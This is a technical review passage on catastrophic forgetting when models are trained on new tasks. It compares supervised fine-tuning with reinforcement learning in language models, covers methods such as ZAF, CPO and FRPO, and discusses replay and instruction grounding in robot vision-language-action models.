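Protecting zero-shot ability might also help a model remember the tasks in its sequence. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Stabilizing Zero-Shot Prediction* with BLIP, an image-text model that can judge whether a sentence describes a picture correctly. They used several methods to train BLIP on sequences of five or seven tasks, which covered skills such as recognising colours, sizes and spatial relations. When a method kept the model's accuracy steadier on tasks it had not yet trained on, the model also tended to forget less of the tasks it had already learned.

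They then based a method, ZAF (Zero-shot Antidote to Forgetting), on this observation. It adds a loss term that penalises changes in the model's predictions on unlabelled images and texts unrelated to the tasks. ZAF compares the current model with the one from the previous task, whereas ZSCL compares it with the original.

Gao and colleagues added the same term to five training methods. The table gives forgetting in points on a seven-task benchmark.

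| Method | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| Layered-LoRA | 13.9 | 10.4 |
| MoE-Adapters | 23.7 | 6.3 |
| ConStruct-VL | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| EMA-LoRA (with the term, this is ZAF) | 17.3 | 3.4 |

Forgetting also fell for all five methods on two other benchmarks. Because the researchers changed only the loss, this is good evidence that the added term reduces forgetting, but weaker evidence that it does so by keeping zero-shot predictions steady. The term keeps the model's behaviour in general close to what it was before, which would preserve performance on both old and future tasks. Steady zero-shot accuracy would then be a result of the model changing little rather than the cause of reduced forgetting.

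On MTIL, a method can keep more zero-shot accuracy (Transfer) than another and still finish with lower accuracy on the tasks it has learned (Last). iCaRL lost more Transfer than LwF but had a higher Last score. In ZSCL, the weight penalty raised Transfer from 62.2 to 68.1 and lowered Last from 84.5 to 83.6. RAIL's rule would preserve zero-shot accuracy even if its classifier forgot every task it had learned.

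Gao and colleagues also argue from theory that errors on old and future tasks have upper bounds of the same form. This does not show that the errors rise and fall together, because the bounds include a term for how much each task differs from those the model has trained on, and two quantities below the same limit can still vary independently.

ZSCL did badly in these experiments, finishing the seven-task benchmark at 60.3%, below unprotected LoRA at 69.6%, and forgetting slightly more. This may be weak evidence about distillation from the original model, because Gao and colleagues report one initial learning rate, 0.00125, for all experiments. That rate is over 100 times the highest Zheng and colleagues tried, and ZSCL updates every weight in the model, while LoRA trains only small added matrices.

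## Language models: supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

A language model trained on a new task can lose skills that have little to do with that task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a benchmark that compares a model's conversational answers with GPT-4's. Llama's answers won 41.6% of the comparisons before further training, 23.5% after training on detailed instructions, 11.6% after training on general-knowledge questions, and 0% after training on arithmetic puzzles. In the last case, the model may have started to treat every request as an arithmetic puzzle rather than forgotten how to converse.

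These losses followed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Chen and colleagues also trained the model on the same tasks with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns from outputs it has just produced. With RL, the model's win rate stayed between 41.2% and 43.1%.

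### What low-rank training saves and costs

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids much of this by training only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, or 0.8% of that number. The common optimiser AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, so LoRA cuts the memory for these averages to 0.8%. Storing a separate set of changes for each task also takes little space. Computing time falls much less, because every example still passes through the whole model.

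However, at rank 16, BA can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions, so the model may learn a task less well if the task requires a broader change.

LoRA doesn't guarantee that old abilities survive, either, as the experiments with CLIP and BLIP showed. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 32 billion parameters for safety, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, with and without LoRA and at three learning rates. Both safety and helpfulness fell as the models' outputs moved further from those before fine-tuning, though larger models kept more of each.

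The usual measure of how far outputs have moved is the KL divergence. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it is zero when two models give every output the same probability. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to output y, and π(y) the probability after training, then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln [π₀(y) / π(y)]

This version is large when the trained model has nearly stopped producing outputs that the original often produced. Swapping π₀ and π gives the reverse version, which is large when the trained model often produces outputs that the original almost never did.

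### Comparing SFT and RL at equal accuracy

A method can forget little because it has learned little, so *RL's Razor* compared SFT with RL at the same accuracy on the new task. The paper trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, an open model from Alibaba, with different learning rates, batch sizes and lengths of training. For each method, it plotted the best trade-offs between new and old abilities, a curve much like Ramasesh and colleagues' forgetting frontier.

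The three new tasks were solving maths problems, answering chemistry questions and calling software tools. Six general benchmarks measured the old abilities, which were common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), resistance to popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval).

The RL method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model wrote 64 answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If 16 of the 64 are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The training objective included no penalty for moving away from the original model.

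RL raised accuracy on the new task while leaving the benchmark scores for old abilities almost unchanged. With SFT, gains on the new task always came with some loss of old abilities. On chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of these abilities at moderate new-task accuracy, but lost them quickly as that accuracy approached its highest levels. On maths, even a small gain in accuracy came with a sharp decline in old abilities.

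The choice of SFT answers may have worsened the maths result. They came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that writes long chains of reasoning, so the small model had to learn an unfamiliar style as well as the maths. Answers closer to Qwen's own style might have done less damage.

RL also changed the models' internal features less than SFT did. The researchers gave the models random paragraphs from Wikipedia and checked whether paragraphs that had similar features before training still had similar features afterward. On a scale where 1 means that these similarities are unchanged, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model of similar accuracy scored 0.56, so SFT had changed more than the format of the answers.

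### Odd and even digits

To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers needed many more training runs than is practical with a language model, so they used a three-layer network and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The network had to output any digit with the same parity as the one pictured. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Many models can therefore be equally accurate while behaving differently, just as a language model can solve a problem in many ways.

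The network first learned this digit-parity task and clothing classification from 500 pictures each. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell. The RL version received a reward for answering with any digit of the right parity. One SFT version learned to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and another used two labels for each parity.

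Suppose that the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. Here are two ways to raise the probability of a correct answer from 80% to 95%:

| Outputs after training | Probability of 0 | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the even digits | 19% | 19% | 1% | 0.14 |
| Concentrated on 0 | 91% | 1% | 1% | 1.77 |

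The two networks are equally accurate, but the second is almost 13 times as far from the original by this measure, because it has nearly stopped giving four answers that the original gave often.

Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting rose with the KL divergence measured on the digit task, and SFT and RL fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, so it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL divergence predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. The R² was at most 0.58 for the size of the changes to the weights and 0.55 for the size of the changes to the internal features. For the language models, a quadratic fit to KL divergence had an R² of 0.71, so KL divergence was a useful predictor there too but left much of the variation unexplained.

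This correlation could arise because longer or more aggressive training increases both quantities, so the researchers ran a more direct test. For each image, they set the probability of the wrong digits to zero, kept the original network's relative probabilities for the correct ones, and sampled SFT labels from the resulting distribution. In the example, each even digit would get 20%. Of all perfectly accurate distributions, this one is closest to the original in KL divergence.

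SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. The labels train the network directly towards the closest solution, whereas RL only tends towards it, and its random sampling can favour some correct digits over others by chance. SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network did as well as RL. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities if its answers are well chosen. But for a language model, nobody can list all the correct answers to a question and work out the ideal mixture.

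### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80. In ten typical attempts, it multiplies 80 by 0.15 six times, adds a tenth of 80 to a twentieth of 80 once, and makes a mistake three times. If training makes the model reproduce the seven correct answers, its use of the first method rises from 60% to about 86%, and its use of the second from 10% to about 14%. The mistakes disappear, but the model still uses the same two methods in the same proportion.

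Suppose a teacher's demonstrations always use the second method. SFT has to raise the model's use of that method from 10% towards 100% and almost eliminate the first, even though the first was correct. The change would be larger still if the demonstrations showed a method the model never uses. RL could not make that change directly, because it can only reward answers that the model produces.

In practice, RL updates change the ratio between the two methods. The more common method appears in more samples and tends to gain more, so the model may end up using it almost exclusively. Even so, this is a method the model already used most of the time before RL.

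RL also learns from wrong answers, which SFT never sees, and this could have been the real reason it forgets less. *RL's Razor* tests this on the chemistry task and finds that training on fresh answers from the model itself mattered more than learning from wrong ones. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while one that used right and wrong answers written in advance by other models forgot about as much as SFT.

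### Fresh answers and stale ones

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle where given numbers are combined to reach a target. They then measured the average change across the other two tasks, plus a set of competition maths problems and two safety tests. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss means that the other scores improved on average.

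| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
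| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Models trained with RL usually lost almost none of their other abilities. SFT improved instruction following more than RL did, so RL might have preserved more in that case partly because it taught the model less. On Countdown, however, RL gained more than twice as much as SFT and still preserved the other abilities. A lower learning rate reduced the damage from SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data.

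Chen and colleagues' version of GRPO penalized KL divergence from the original model. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older RL method that does not compare each answer with the group's average. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO. Their losses were similarly small, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.7 points when trained to follow instructions.

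The most informative result comes from "Self-SFT", in which the original model wrote five answers to each question before training, and SFT then made two passes over the correct ones. Although the answers were the model's own, training on them caused severe forgetting. After learning general knowledge this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the larger model's answers.

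This fits poorly with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. Training on only the original model's correct answers is the language-model counterpart of using the specially chosen digit labels, so it should have been among the safest forms of SFT. The difference may arise because five samples poorly represent the range of texts the model might write. With a high learning rate, the model can memorise those samples instead of learning the distribution they came from. The digit task has only ten possible outputs, so this problem hardly arises there.

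Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the training data, then used SFT to train the models on those answers. This matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. It also takes less computation than RL, which needs new answers at every step. SFT on answers saved from an earlier RL run produced slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than RL itself.

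They also tested the KL finding on their two smallest models. RL had the lowest divergence and forgot the least in all six combinations of model and task. But the correlation over all the runs was only 0.52, and between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six combinations. The correlation may be weak partly because it pools tasks with very different answers. The divergences ranged from less than 1 to more than 1,200, which suggests they were summed over whole answers and so depended on length. Pooling cannot explain the mixed results within a single task, though. KL divergence separates RL from SFT well, but it predicts less reliably which of two kinds of SFT will forget more.

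### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

RL needs a way to score answers, but for many tasks people have only demonstrations. On-policy distillation can help in these cases. The model being trained, called the student, generates an answer, and a teacher model computes the probability of each possible next token at each position in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets guidance at every token while still learning from its own text. Lambert covers this method alongside RL as one of the main ways to train a model after pre-training.

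In self-distillation, the teacher can be the same model with a demonstration placed in its input. For the earlier percentage problem, the demonstration might add a tenth of the number to a twentieth of it. After reading this, the teacher may understand the approach and explain it in its own words. The student attempts the problem without seeing the demonstration and learns to match the teacher. SFT would instead train the student to reproduce the demonstrator's exact wording, including features unrelated to the maths.

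Self-distillation depends on how well the model can use a demonstration given only in its context. If the demonstration doesn't change the model's predictions, the teacher's predictions are the same as the student's and provide no training signal. Tasks far from anything in pre-training are therefore hard for self-distillation, and also for RL if the model never produces a correct answer to reward.

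### RL on recent and unfamiliar tasks

Luo and colleagues challenged the view that RL naturally resists forgetting. They trained Qwen3-VL models on the five tasks of their MRCL benchmark, in the order medical images, navigation, geometry, jigsaws and financial charts. They tested GRPO, two of its variants (Dr. GRPO and GSPO) and their own method, CPO. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Forgetting is the mean over the first four tasks, and the last column is an average over ten benchmarks outside the sequence.

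| Training | Just after each task (%) | After all five tasks (%) | Forgetting (points) | Other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.5 | – | 59.5 |
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 8.2 | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | 13.2 | 51.8 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 17.7 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 3.0 | 64.3 |

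With every standard RL method, the model forgot a substantial part of what it had learned and also lost 6 to 9 points on the outside benchmarks. A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, still forgot 17.3 points with GSPO and 11.9 with GRPO.

Much of the forgetting was on navigation. GSPO raised navigation accuracy to 85.9%, but accuracy fell to 59.6% after training on geometry and 39.9% after jigsaws, and ended at 43.2%. An answer counts only if every step of the route is right, which magnifies small errors. If a route has ten steps and each is independently right with the same probability, 98.5% accuracy per step gives 86% of routes correct, while 92% gives 43%. The drop in accuracy may therefore exaggerate how much of the skill the model lost. Accuracy on the other three tasks still fell by an average of 9.3 points under GSPO.

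Luo and colleagues found that models trained with SFT forgot about twice as much as models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. However, they trained the SFT models to give only the answer and the GRPO models to reason step by step first. They did this so that SFT wouldn't get extra supervision from written reasoning, but some of the SFT models' forgetting could come from learning not to reason.

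### Why the studies disagree

All three studies found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. They disagree about whether the forgetting RL does cause is small enough to ignore, which is a smaller disagreement than their titles suggest.

The number of tasks is one likely reason. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both train a model on a single new task and then test its earlier abilities. On MRCL, accuracy losses accumulated over several tasks. GSPO's accuracy on medical images was down 1.5 points after the second task, navigation, and 10.9 points by the end.

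The studies also measure the loss of different abilities. The single-task studies test abilities that the model learned in its original training, possibly from a large amount of varied data. Most of the forgetting on MRCL is of skills the model learned a few hundred training steps earlier, which may be easier to overwrite. This cannot be the whole explanation, because RL also lowered scores on benchmarks outside the sequence.

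Unfamiliar tasks may require larger changes to a model, and a simulation by Chen and colleagues shows how RL could then cause forgetting. They represented a model's outputs as numbers on a line, with one hump of probability for old knowledge and another for its first attempts at a new task. Training had to move the second hump to a target. SFT drew probability away from the old hump, and the overlap with old knowledge fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. RL moved the second hump and left the old one nearly intact. When they placed the target further away, RL also caused forgetting. When the model started with only one hump, RL reduced the overlap more than SFT did, by 0.70 against 0.64.

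A low starting score does not necessarily mean a large distance in the sense used in this simulation, because a model can already produce most of the steps a task needs and still seldom get the whole answer right. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 60 points on Countdown under RL without getting worse on other tasks. Navigation may have required more new behaviour than Countdown, but nobody has measured both on the same model.

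The studies also used different models. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 handle only text in these experiments, while the Qwen3-VL models are newer and also process images. Training on pictures of grids and jigsaws could disturb visual abilities that the text studies didn't test. With GSPO, the score for describing charts on the outside benchmarks fell from 71.6% to 48.3%.

Penalties on KL divergence explain little of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues present the failure of GRPO's penalty as evidence against *RL's Razor*, but the RL models in *RL's Razor* had no such penalty, and its finding concerns how far a model has moved by the end of training, whatever the cause. Luo and colleagues' own results also support the penalty more than their conclusion suggests. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it cut forgetting from 13.6 to 8.2 points and raised final accuracy by 3.7 points, while reducing initial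 learning by 0.7 points. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it reduced learning by 7 points and final accuracy by 2. Their stronger objection is that divergence on the current task can miss changes in behaviour on earlier ones.

The most useful test would train one model on MRCL's tasks both separately and in sequence, with SFT answers that include reasoning. If the model lost little after RL on each separate task, accumulation across tasks would be the main cause. If training on navigation alone did serious damage, the task's unfamiliarity would matter more.

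### Protecting old abilities during and before later training

CPO (Continual Policy Optimization), the best method in the MRCL table, adds a restriction to GSPO. After each task, it finds the weights that moved most and puts them on a protected list. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these are the top 2.5% in each group of weights. During later tasks, it adds a penalty to the RL loss:

penalty = (100 / n) × Σ |θ_k − θ̃_k|

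Here n is the number of protected weights, θ_k is the current value of a protected weight, and θ̃_k is its value at the end of the previous task. The idea is that weights that changed a lot during a task are probably important for it. CPO needs no stored examples and little extra computation.

The results depend on both the choice of weights and the form of the penalty. With a random list of the same size, final accuracy was 56.2%, about the same as GSPO's 55.9% and far below CPO's 67.3%. When Luo and colleagues squared the changes instead of taking their absolute size, final accuracy dropped to 57.4%. The absolute penalty is the same for moving ten weights by 0.001 each as for moving one by 0.01, but the squared penalty is only a tenth as large for the ten small movements, so many small movements can add up.

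CPO reduced forgetting to 2.2 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only to 14.4 points in the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 18.5 for GSPO. Smaller models may have fewer weights available for new tasks. The comparisons include several RL methods but no replay, LoRA or older methods that protect important weights, so they do not show that CPO is the best way to preserve old abilities.

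CPO's gains on the outside benchmarks are also hard to interpret. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 56.9% to 73.9% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures. Luo and colleagues suggest that skills from one task carried over to others, but some of the starting scores look too low. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 50.8% on MathVista, below the smaller model. It may have had trouble with the answer format, in which case training that rewards properly formatted answers would raise its score without improving its reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model also got worse on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, falling from 68.2% to 49.4%.

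CPO works only if whoever trains the model next chooses to use it. The developer of an open model has no such control, so Sabbaghi and colleagues try to make abilities robust before release. Their method, FRPO (Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization), considers every model within a certain KL divergence of the current one and maximises the lowest average reward among them. This leads to an objective that penalises unreliable behaviour:

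value = −λ ln E[e^(−r/λ)]

E is the average over the model's answers, r is the reward, and a smaller λ gives more weight to bad answers. With λ = 1, a model that always earns 0.8 has a value of 0.80. A model that earns 1 in 80% of its answers and 0 in the rest has the same average reward but a value of only 0.70. Later fine-tuning could make the second model's bad answers more common, while the first model has none.

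Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models on maths with either FRPO or GRPO, then fine-tuned them to write code. After fine-tuning, the FRPO models' accuracy on a set of competition maths problems was 22% higher than that of the GRPO models. This protection came from the earlier training and did not depend on special precautions during fine-tuning.

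## Robot control models: low forgetting, and what the tests leave out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, the positions of a robot's joints and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next movements. Developers usually build one on top of an image-text model. Pi0, which has about 3 billion parameters, adds a small action module to PaliGemma, an image-text model whose image encoder is a version of SigLIP. Pi0's developers then trained the combined model on demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

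Image-text pre-training teaches a model little about moving an arm, but it teaches the model to recognise objects such as bowls and stoves and connect them with words. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* tested how much this helps by training three versions of Pi0 on the same tasks, with plenty of replay. The version with random starting weights succeeded in 66% of attempts, the one that started from PaliGemma in 90%, and the full Pi0, which had also been trained on robot data, in 86%. In this test, image-text pre-training accounted for the entire gain. The robot data helped when there was very little replay.

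### The LIBERO task sequences

Most of these studies use LIBERO, a simulated robot arm with sets of tasks called suites. Four suites of ten tasks each are common:

| Suite | What differs between tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the object starts | Move the bowl beside the ramekin to the plate |
| Object | Which object to move | Put the alphabet soup in the basket |
| Goal | What to do, in one unchanging scene | Open the cabinet's middle drawer |
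| LIBERO-10, or Long | Nearly everything, including the scene | Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it |

In the standard procedure, the model learns each task by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. After each training stage, researchers have it attempt the tasks it has learned, often 50 times each, and the simulator checks whether each attempt reached the goal.

The usual forgetting score averages the drop in a task's success rate over all later stages. If success is 90% just after the task is learned, then 80%, 60% and 40% after each of the next three tasks, the drops are 10, 30 and 50 points, so the score is 30. Measuring the drop only at the final stage would give 50.

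### How much replay the models need

The March 2026 study compared Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model of similar size, with small policies trained from scratch. Half of each training batch came from stored frames of earlier tasks. The table shows forgetting in points, averaged over Spatial, Object and Goal.

| Model | 10 frames per task (0.2%) | 100 frames (2%) | 1,000 frames (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
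| Pi0 | 58 | 12 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 75 | 18 | 2 |
| Small transformer | 71 | 46 | 26 |
| Small diffusion policy | 78 | 52 | 10 |

The paper's text describes zero forgetting as common with 2% of the data, but its tables show 12 and 18 points of forgetting at that level. Forgetting gets close to zero only with about 20% of the data. On the more varied LIBERO-10, storing 100 frames per task left GR00T with 53 points of forgetting and Pi0 with 23.

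Without replay, the two pre-trained models lost 56 to 76 points to forgetting on the two suites tested, and a regularisation method hardly helped. The "surprising resistance" to forgetting therefore depends on replay. GR00T lost 75 points on Object even though its image and language parts stayed frozen throughout, so keeping the inherited ability to process images and text does not by itself preserve the skills learned later.

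The small policies have 15 to 26 million parameters, so their greater forgetting could come from their size as well as their lack of pre-training. The three versions of Pi0 allow a fairer comparison. With 1,000 stored frames per task, even the version with random starting weights forgot nothing, though it learned the tasks less well. Pre-training reduced forgetting mainly when few frames were stored for replay.

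### Reinforcement learning without replay

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, got low forgetting without storing anything. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, on five tasks from each of three suites, one after another. Training used RL with GRPO and rewarded only successful attempts. They trained LoRA matrices of rank 32 and merged nothing from earlier copies of the model. They tested zero-shot ability on the other five tasks in each suite.

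| Suite | Trained tasks, before and after (%) | Forgetting (points) | Held-out tasks, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9 → 81.2 | 0.3 | 51.5 → 57.1 |
| Object | 55.6 → 93.2 | 1.0 | 19.6 → 25.4 |
| Long | 83.0 → 89.8 | −2.4 | 83.4 → 86.6 |

Training on all five tasks at once gave only slightly higher success rates of 85.8%, 95.7% and 90.5%. There was almost no forgetting for specialized methods to prevent, and several of these methods slowed learning. Forgetting also stayed below 2 points with other task orders, and with two other VLAs in different simulators.

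"Zero-shot" has a narrow meaning here, because the held-out tasks come from the same suites as the trained ones and the model had already learned from demonstrations in each suite (10 for Spatial and Object, 432 for Long). The demonstrations were included so that the model would sometimes succeed and earn rewards. Hu and colleagues also chose training tasks that the model could already do some of the time, whereas Luo and colleagues, who found substantial forgetting under RL, chose unfamiliar ones.

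To find out why the recipe worked, Hu and colleagues removed one component at a time on Spatial. The first column of results below is derived from their final scores and forgetting scores.

| Training | Just after each task (%) | At the end (%) | Forgetting (points) | Held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of RL | 93 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
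| All weights instead of LoRA | 40 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Small network instead of the VLA | 22 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

Each removal ruined the final result, but only the first clearly caused forgetting. With supervised fine-tuning instead of RL, the model learned the tasks better but then lost most of what it had learned. This matches the heavy forgetting of Pi0 and GR00T without replay and the finding in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training keeps a model closer to its original behaviour.

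In the other two cases, the training itself seems to have failed. The full-weight version succeeded in 57% of attempts before the sequence and 40% just after training on each task. The small network fell from 67% to 22%. Hu and colleagues trained all the weights at the same learning rate they used for LoRA, which may be too high for full-weight training. The small network differed from the VLA in both size and pre-training, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two matters.

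LoRA's benefit may come from making smaller changes than full fine-tuning, and does not seem to come from restricting those changes to a few directions. At rank 512, LoRA's changes covered nearly as many directions as those of full fine-tuning but were about a tenth as large in total, and forgetting was only 0.6 points.

### The same tasks under changed conditions

In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) repeated the Pi0 experiment with 1,000 stored frames per task and again found almost no forgetting. They then tested the same tasks in LIBERO-Plus, which changes one thing at a time: the camera angle, lighting, background, object layout, robot's starting position, instruction wording, or amount of sensor noise. The table shows averages over these seven changes.

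| Suite | Just after learning, standard (%) | Just after learning, changed (%) | Forgetting, standard (points) | Forgetting, changed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79 | 52 | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | 91 | 64 | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | 72 | 47 | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 56 | 18 | −3.6 | 16 |

The changed conditions made the tasks harder from the start, but the model could still do many of them just after learning them. After it learned one or two more tasks, its success under these conditions had often dropped to about zero, while its standard score stayed the same or improved. The 16-point drop on LIBERO-10 was a loss of nearly the whole score, which started at only 18.

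The demonstrations and the stored frames all show standard conditions. Suppose a robot can pick up a bowl either by looking for it or by moving to roughly where it stood in the demonstrations. Both strategies work in the standard scenes, so replaying those scenes does little to preserve the robot's ability to look for the bowl. If later training weakens that ability, nobody will notice until the robot has to pick up a bowl that has been moved.

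In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of hidden change directly. They trained a VLA on a second task while replaying 100 frames from the first, and compared its responses before and after. In two training runs, its responses changed 22 and 68 times as much on other frames from the same demonstrations as on the replayed ones. iCaRL's stored pictures had the same limit with CLIP.

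All three main findings can be true because the studies measure different things. The replay studies with standard LIBERO scenes test whether a model can still do its tasks in the scenes where it learned them. Hu and colleagues test this too, along with closely related tasks. They varied the camera, lighting and robot position between tasks but kept them fixed within each task, so they did not test a learned task under new conditions. Ruiz and colleagues measure how far each skill extends beyond its training scenes, and a model can lose much of that ability without scoring lower on the standard test.

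The ability to cope with changed scenes probably came largely from pre-training, since the demonstrations did not teach it, but Ruiz and colleagues did not train a randomly initialised model to check this. They also tested only one model, in one training run, and always with replay. They did not train on all ten tasks at once, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from learning in sequence and how much from long training on standard scenes. Nor did they test RL, which might preserve more of this robustness because the model's own attempts take it into situations that demonstrations never show.

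The features from Pi0's image encoder changed little, even in the altered scenes. The later layers, which combine images with text and produce movements, changed more. Success also held up or fell sharply in much the same places whichever condition changed, with average correlations of 0.73 on Spatial and 0.82 on Object. A general weakening of the link between seeing and acting fits this pattern better than seven separate weaknesses, though the evidence is correlational.

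### Old instructions, new goals

A model can also fail at a task it has learned when the instruction is reworded. On the Goal suite, rewording cut Pi0's success rate from 72% to 25%, even when it was tested right after learning. All ten tasks in that suite share one scene, so only the instruction tells the robot which task to do.

Chen and colleagues found that later training can make a VLA respond to an old instruction by doing the new task. In two training runs, a VLA first learned to put a bowl on the stove, succeeding in 43 and 39 of 50 attempts. It then learned to put the bowl on a cabinet while replaying 100 frames of the stove task. When told again to put the bowl on the stove, it could still pick up and place the bowl, but it put it on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 attempts.

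Their remedy, Cross-Instruction Anchoring, resembles ZSCL's distillation for CLIP. It pairs images from the new task with instructions from old ones and trains the model to respond as the previous version did. With the same 100 stored frames per task, this raised OpenVLA-OFT's average final success on three suites from 72.5% to 92.6%. Pairing the images with the new task's instruction instead gave worse results than replay alone, probably because the model then had to imitate both the demonstrations and its previous version, which had never learned the task.

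*Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but gives more weight to pairs where the scene contains the objects in the instruction. Preserving a response to "put the bowl on the stove" is of little use in a scene with neither a bowl nor a stove.

Standard success rates can hide this problem when the scene alone reveals the task. Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?*, therefore test policies with paraphrased instructions after each stage. They found that methods with strong continual-learning scores do not always keep behaviour reliably tied to language. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) shows that this weakness also occurs outside continual learning. Its robot policies encoded a changed instruction internally but often failed to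 switch to the new target.

### Tests on real robots

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, the successor to Pi0, on ten real-world tasks such as stacking bowls, folding a towel and packing a bag. Five tasks used one arm and five used two. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with credit for partly completed tasks.

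Without replay, the model lost 81 points on earlier one-arm tasks and 69 on two-arm tasks. With replay, it lost nothing and finished both sequences at 97.2. The real-world losses without replay are close to the 56 to 76 points that Pi0 and GR00T lost in the LIBERO simulation, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as worse than in simulation.

They also agree that a small store of demonstrations can be enough. For the one-arm sequence, ten demonstrations shared among all earlier tasks prevented forgetting, and one demonstration per task limited it to 9 points. Forgetting also depended on how often training used the stored demonstrations. When only 5% of training batches came from the store, forgetting was 21 points, even with 100 demonstrations stored.

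Alternating between one-arm and two-arm tasks was harder. One-arm training taught the model to keep the other arm still, which damaged the two-arm skills. More replay, weighted towards two-arm tasks, reduced average forgetting over all ten tasks to 2.7 points.

Chen and colleagues found much more forgetting on a real robot. Their π0.5 model learned to put an orange on a cutting board, then to move sliced starfruit to a plate, and finally to put an orange in a bowl. With 100 stored frames per task, success on the first task fell from 90% to 20%, and in 12 of 20 attempts the robot moved the orange towards the bowl instead. Cross-Instruction Anchoring kept success at 95%. Zhu and colleagues stored whole demonstrations, and most of their tasks involved different objects, so the scene alone was probably enough to identify the task. Two conflicting tasks with the same orange are a harder test of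 whether the robot still follows instructions.

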